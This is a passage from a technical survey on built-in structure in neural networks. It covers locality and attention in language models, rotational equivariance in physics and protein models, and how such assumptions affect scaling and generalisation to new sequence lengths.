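The same researchers brought a transformer with rotary position encoding to 85.7% on these five tasks, compared with MEGA's 86.3%, without a separate pretraining stage. They varied the training images, reordered the numbers in calculations where order doesn't matter, and trained the network to fill in missing bytes while it learned to classify. Accuracy fell to 69.5% when freely learned position vectors replaced the rotary encoding, and to 65.0% when the rotary encoding stayed but these training methods were removed. The transformer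 therefore needed both a suitable position encoding and better use of the data to reach this accuracy.

They also tested gMLP, whose long kernels have no built-in decay with distance. With the improved training it averaged 86.0%, slightly above S4 and one of its successors. According to Miralles-González and colleagues, gMLP's designers had found that its freely learned weights between positions came to depend only on the offset between them. The network had thus learned weight sharing from text, which fully connected networks had failed to do from photographs.

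Building in locality also helps on this benchmark. Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, improved transformers' scores by making attention smoother and more local. *WaveSSM* (2026), however, describes a model that beat S4 on four of the six tasks but could not learn Path-X, and attributes this failure to a trade-off between a strong local bias and very long-range connections.

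Rankings also depend on which tasks are included. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) compared eleven efficient transformers and found that leaving out one task could change which model ranked first. Researchers still use the benchmark to test long-range ability, for example in *Preconditioned Attention* (2026).

### Attention in current language models

Companies rarely publish the designs of their closed models, so open ones are the best guide to current practice. Few open models have paragraphs or chapters built into their architecture. Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) uses full attention in every layer. Many later models mix full attention with sliding windows. In Google's Gemma 3 (2025), five of every six layers attend only within a 1,024-token window. OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025) alternates full attention with 128-token windows.

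Each token in a language model attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so full attention over the 130,000-token book takes about 8.5 × 10⁹ scores per head rather than 1.69 × 10¹⁰. A layer with a window of 1,024 needs about 1.3 × 10⁸. Six full layers therefore need about 5.6 times as many scores as six layers arranged as in Gemma 3. A strict hierarchy gives a much larger reduction, about a thousandfold, but in Gemma 3's arrangement every sixth layer uses full attention, so tokens on page 300 can still attend directly to tokens on page 3.

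Google adopted this design to save memory and reported that it hardly changed prediction quality. This shows that most layers can do without distant tokens, but not that locality helps them learn.

Sparse attention saves computation without assuming that nearby tokens matter most. In DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from 2025, a small component scores all earlier tokens, and the main attention reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores. DeepSeek reported roughly the same quality as its previous model at a lower cost on long inputs. The company's earlier Native Sparse Attention uses a kind of hierarchy. It summarises blocks of text but keeps the original words available, and uses the summaries to choose which blocks to read in full. It also always reads the most recent tokens. In a test with a 27-billion-weight model, this design scored slightly higher on average than full attention.

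Short convolutions provide better evidence that locality helps learning, because they add a little computation instead of removing any. Mamba-2 and several other alternatives to attention include convolutions that span four tokens. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, added similar "Canon layers" to transformers and other networks. A typical Canon layer replaces the vector hₜ of each token with

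hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

where the weights w are learned and the same at every position. Attention can also pass information from one token to the next, but it has to learn to find the neighbour first. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, Canon layers let transformers solve reasoning problems with about twice as many steps, and transformers without any position encoding caught up with those that had a rotary one. The clearest results come from artificial tasks. Allen-Zhu chose these because differences between architectures are hard to separate from chance in ordinary pretraining at the scale academics can afford, with about 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens.

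## Whether the advantage lasts at scale and on new kinds of input

In physics, designers often know which assumptions hold, whereas for photographs and text they have to guess. For example, the forces between the atoms of a molecule do not depend on which way the molecule faces. Simulators can also supply millions of examples, so researchers can build an exactly correct assumption into a network and measure how much it helps as data and compute grow.

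The assumption in these experiments is equivariance to rotation instead of shifts, so turning the input by 90 degrees turns the prediction by 90 degrees.

### Colliding objects

In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how rigid objects move as they fall and collide. Each network receives the positions of three to ten objects at two moments and predicts their positions at a third. Each object's surface is a mesh of triangles, and every triangle is one input, so an average scene has about 5,500 inputs. They compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has a similar overall design but is equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections.

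The rotational symmetry is exact only if gravity rotates with the scene. If a rotation-equivariant network is given a single ball at rest but not the direction of gravity, it can only predict that the ball will stay still, because nothing in the input distinguishes one direction from another. Brehmer and colleagues therefore include the direction of gravity in the input.

They varied the training compute C from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, with practically unlimited data. The lowest error L that each network could reach followed

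standard transformer: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant transformer: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

According to these formulas, the standard transformer's error is 2.3 times the equivariant one's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. To match the equivariant transformer's error, it would need about 21 times as much compute at the smallest budget and 9 times as much at the largest. If the trend continued, the two lines would meet at around 10²⁷ operations. But the uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap heavily, so the lines may well be parallel, which is how Brehmer and colleagues interpret them.

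Brehmer and colleagues found that two models with the same nominal number of operations could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, so a model that needs one-ninth as many operations may not train any faster. Their equivariant network splits its work into many small operations, which their software ran inefficiently.

A second experiment fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. The equivariant network's lead grew substantially as examples became scarcer. Data augmentation, which here meant transforming each scene at random on every pass through the data, removed that extra lead. With thousands of passes, the augmented standard transformer used data as efficiently as the equivariant one. With a single pass, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead. Augmentation made up for a lack of examples but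 not of compute, probably because the standard transformer has to use training steps on different orientations, whereas an equivariant network handles them all from the start.

The best way to use extra compute also differs between the two networks. With ten times the compute, the standard transformer does best with about twice as many weights and five times as much training data, while the equivariant one does best with 4.8 times as many weights and 2.1 times as much data. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that the equivariant network can represent free fall with very few weights but needs many more to predict collisions precisely.

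In both networks, half of the attention heads connected only triangles on the same object, and the output stage forced each object to move as a rigid whole. The experiment therefore measures what symmetry adds to a model that already has some hierarchy built in.

### Forces between atoms

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. Their networks take the type and position of every atom in a molecule and predict the molecule's energy and the force on each atom. Rotating the molecule leaves the energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. The training set had 34 million molecular structures.

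The comparison covers four message-passing networks, which repeatedly update each atom's vector using information from other atoms. The last column of the table follows from the compute exponent γ, since halving the error takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute.

| Network | How it represents geometry | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, with no symmetry built in | 0.31 | 0.142 | 132× |
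| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.173 | 55× |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.255 | 15× |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors, which describe directions in more detail | 0.75 | 0.403 | 5.6× |

These curves diverge, which is the best outcome for built-in structure. The slopes also had the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time in GPU-hours, so the slower operations of equivariant networks did not cancel the benefit.

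Teaching the symmetry through training did not have the same effect. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh penalized the unconstrained network for errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. This multiplied the compute by six and left the compute exponent unchanged. They also trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted. With augmentation, it returned to its old exponent of about 0.14, and eSEN's lead kept growing. As with the colliding objects, augmentation made up for missing data but did little else.

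Symmetry alone seems to account for a small part of the improvement in exponents, although Ngo and Ravanbakhsh attribute the improvement to the degree of symmetry in the architecture. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all build in rotational symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Going from no symmetry to EGNN raises the exponent by only 0.03. Most of the improvement comes with richer descriptions of geometry, such as angles and higher-order tensors. Within eSEN, raising the highest tensor order from 2 to 4 also improved the exponent. Knowing the symmetry does let a designer build such descriptions correctly.

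Existing theory does not explain the size of the effect either. One theory ties scaling exponents to the number of dimensions in the data. A molecule of 50 atoms has 150 coordinates, and ignoring its orientation removes only three of them, too few to account for the effect.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's baseline may also have been weak. They used a basic message-passing network because standard transformers became unstable when scaled up for this task. Brehmer and colleagues used a transformer baseline, matched closely to the equivariant network, and found no clear difference in exponents. Both studies were small by current standards. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh stopped enlarging their models when the models filled the memory of one GPU.

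### Protein models that dropped equivariance

Some of the best-known models of molecules do without equivariance. AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report that they left out equivariance to rotation and translation to simplify the architecture, which did not need it. AlphaFold 2, its predecessor, gave each amino acid its own frame of reference, but they had noticed that removing most of this machinery lowered accuracy only modestly. The last stage of AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model that works directly on atom coordinates and is trained on randomly rotated and shifted structures.

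AlphaFold 3 predicts protein complexes more accurately than AlphaFold-Multimer, the earlier version for complexes. This does not show how much equivariance helped, because Abramson and colleagues changed much else at the same time. They also kept much specialised structure. Most of the network still consists of 48 blocks that maintain a vector for every pair of molecular parts and process these pairs largely as AlphaFold 2 did.

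SimpleFold, from Apple, removes the pair vectors as well. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built it from standard transformer blocks and used random rotations in training to teach it the symmetry. The table gives its average TM-scores on two sets of test proteins. A TM-score measures how closely the overall shape of a prediction matches the real protein, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Model | Pair vectors | Source of information about the sequence | CAMEO22 | CASP14 (harder) |
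|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Related sequences from a database search | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | Yes | Protein language model | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | No | Protein language model | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | No | Protein language model | 0.803 | 0.611 |

ESMFold is the fairest comparison for SimpleFold, because both rely on a language model trained on protein sequences. The larger SimpleFold model was slightly worse than ESMFold on one test and slightly better on the other. AlphaFold 2's large lead on the harder proteins may come mostly from its use of related sequences, which the other two models do not have.

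SimpleFold's training data weaken the case for doing without built-in structure. The largest model learned from about 9 million protein structures, of which only about 160,000 came from experiments. The rest were predictions from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, so SimpleFold learned indirectly from specialised architectures, much as a Vision Transformer can learn from a convolutional teacher. Researchers in a field without a model like AlphaFold would have no such collection to train on.

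SimpleFold also keeps both locality and hierarchy. Its first layers let atoms attend only to atoms in nearby amino acids. It then averages the atoms of each amino acid into one vector, does most of its computation on those vectors, and returns to single atoms at the end. Wang and colleagues justify this design partly by the hierarchical structure of proteins and partly by efficiency.

### What separates the two groups

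The protein results and the force results may be compatible. The protein models show that a network can succeed without equivariance, and the scaling experiments are consistent with that. Neither protein study trained an equivariant version of its model with the same data and compute, so equivariance could have saved compute there too.

If the difference is real, neither the exactness of the symmetry nor the amount of data explains it well. Rotational symmetry is exact in all four cases, and the atomic-force networks had more training examples than SimpleFold. Augmentation doesn't explain it well either, since it left the exponent unchanged for atomic forces.

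The tasks also differ, and this may matter more. A protein model starts from a sequence of amino acids, which has no orientation. In AlphaFold 3, most of the network works on the sequence and the pairs, and only the last stage handles rotated coordinates. A force network receives coordinates at the start, and its output has to point the right way relative to them. Force predictions can also keep improving towards zero error, so a small mistake from an imperfectly learned symmetry continues to matter, whereas it may hardly affect a score for a protein's overall shape.

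Models also differ in how much computation each training step takes. The equivariant transformer in the collision experiment performed about ten times as many operations per weight as the standard one. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's measurements in GPU-hours suggest that a good equivariant design can more than make up for such extra computation. But someone has to build that design, while a standard transformer can use software that many people have already made fast.

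### Ten architectures for text

Language has no exact symmetry that a designer could build into a model, and the evidence on scaling is less favourable to built-in structure. Tay and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures by training about 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion weights, and found that the ranking changed with size. They also found that a model can get better at predicting text while getting worse at tasks that require using it.

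Tay and colleagues' lightweight convolutional model predicted text slightly better at its largest size than at its second-largest, but its score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell from 65.6 to 64.1. The standard transformer's score rose from 78.3 to 81.5 over the same step. They suggest that these tests often require a model to compare two passages, which convolution is poorly equipped to do. This weakness may not show up in the average error in predicting text.

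The SuperGLUE score of ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer, fell from 62.0 to 54.1 as the model grew over three sizes. Sharing weights between layers may not be the cause, because the Universal Transformer does this too, and its text prediction improved with compute almost as steeply as the standard transformer's (a slope of 0.50 against 0.54). Tay and colleagues' version of ALBERT also shared weights between the encoder and decoder.

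Small differences in these slopes are a poor predictor of which designs are used later. Each line is fitted to only three to five main model sizes, all trained for the same number of steps. A transformer with gated feedforward layers had a slope of 0.49, slightly worse than the standard design, yet SimpleFold used gated layers in 2025 because they performed better and trained more stably.

### Sequences of different lengths

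Scale can also mean longer inputs, which test whether a network reuses what it learned on short ones. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* using addition modulo m, in which the total wraps around to zero when it reaches m. For example, with m = 5, the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 has running totals of 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0.

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. In the simplest one they tested, called a dense state space model, the memory vector h follows

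hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁

where the matrix A depends only on the current number xₜ. This is weight sharing across time, and it suits the task perfectly, since every running total depends only on the previous total and the new number. The other main recurrent network was an LSTM. A transformer can look back at all the numbers at once, so nothing forces it to work step by step.

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the networks in three ways. Some networks gave each running total as they read the corresponding number. Others wrote out all the running totals after reading the whole sequence, as a language model does when it reasons in steps. The rest gave only the final total. For each combination of network, training method, modulus and length, they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task, which took more than 200,000 training runs in total.

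The table shows the examples needed for m = 5 with a mixture of lengths up to 20.

| Network | Totals given while reading | Totals written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2,000,000 | 1,700 |
| LSTM | 80 | 68,100 |
| Dense state space model | 10 | Not learned |

When the training data contained only final totals, the transformer learned the task for lengths up to 5 but failed for lengths up to 10. The dense state space model learned it for lengths up to 30 from about 1,100 examples.

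Ebrahimi and colleagues then measured how much a network shares between lengths. If Nₙ is the number of examples needed to learn length n alone, the sharing factor is

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

where N_joint is the number needed to learn all lengths up to L together. A value above 1 means that learning one length helps with the others. When recurrent networks gave totals while reading, or gave only the final total, κ was well above 1. For the transformer that wrote its totals afterwards, it was 0.28, so training a separate transformer for each length would take about a quarter as many examples as training one for all of them. With m = 5, the transformer could learn sequences of length 10 from 30 examples, but it needed 1,100 for a mixture of lengths up to 10.

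A likely reason is that when the transformer is about to write the next total, the number it has to add is always n places back, where n is the length of the sequence. If all sequences have the same length, it can learn one fixed offset. With mixed lengths, it has to learn a different offset for each or find a more general way to locate the number. The transformer in these experiments followed GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for every position, so its design does little to make it treat different offsets alike.

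Networks that shared what they learned between sequence lengths also worked on new lengths. On sequences twice as long as any in training, the recurrent networks that gave running totals as they read were almost always perfect. The transformers scored close to chance in every setting, even with the largest training sets. Ebrahimi and colleagues found similar patterns of sharing when the networks had to combine rearrangements of five objects, a task in which order matters. These tasks isolate the step-by-step tracking that recurrence suits, so the results are weak evidence of how much data transformers need for ordinary text. Recurrent networks are also less efficient to train, which has limited their use.

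### The cost of a wrong assumption

In the same table, recurrence does badly when the totals come after the whole sequence. The network must then store every number until the output begins, and a recurrent network's memory has a fixed size. The LSTM needed 40 times as many examples as the transformer, and the dense state space model did not learn the task even from the largest training set, which could contain up to 16 million examples. The arithmetic was identical, so changing only the order of the output can turn an assumption that fits the task into a handicap.

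Symmetries carry a similar risk. Nearly all natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, so the mirror image of a correct structure is wrong. SimpleFold's training rotates structures but does not reflect them. Adding reflections, which were harmless for colliding objects, would teach the network to accept incorrect structures.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, measured such mismatches more systematically. They took two parts of a transformer that designers normally fix in advance, the softmax in attention and the curve that the feedforward layers apply to each number, and replaced them with adjustable curves made of straight segments. They tuned these curves to one task, using data not used to train the weights. Several networks with different random starts shared the same curves, so that the curves would suit the task rather than one set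 of weights. The researchers then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch.

On four-digit addition and short nested calculations, the tuned networks learned two to three times as fast as a standard transformer. On some tasks, they also reached higher accuracy and varied less between runs. In a copying task with training sequences of 2 to 10 symbols, a standard transformer failed completely on longer sequences. A position encoding called ALiBi did somewhat better, and tuned curves did better still. However, the tuning used sequences of up to 15 symbols, so the designers had already used some longer examples to choose the architecture.

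Few of these gains carried over to other tasks. When Teney and colleagues trained networks on each task with the curves tuned for every other task, the benefits transferred mainly between closely related tasks, such as ordinary addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many of the mismatched networks did worse than the standard transformer. This shows that a wrong assumption slows learning, but the comparison stopped after a fixed number of training steps, so a mismatched network might still catch up later.

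The results for language were different. On simple children's stories, tuned curves usually raised next-token accuracy by less than one percentage point. Gains were relatively larger on computer code. Curves tuned on one collection of text or code worked about as well on the others. Replacing softmax brought no clear benefit, which suggests that it is already close to the best among similar functions.

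This difference helps to explain why so many specialised components work well on small artificial tasks but are never used in large language models. Large text collections include stories, sums, lists and programs, and an assumption that speeds up learning on one of them may slow it on another. A general design avoids the worst mismatches but learns some tasks slowly. Teney and colleagues worked with tiny models, and the differences may shrink with more data. They also did not try tuning one set of curves on several tasks at once, so it remains open whether specialisation has to do this much harm on other tasks.
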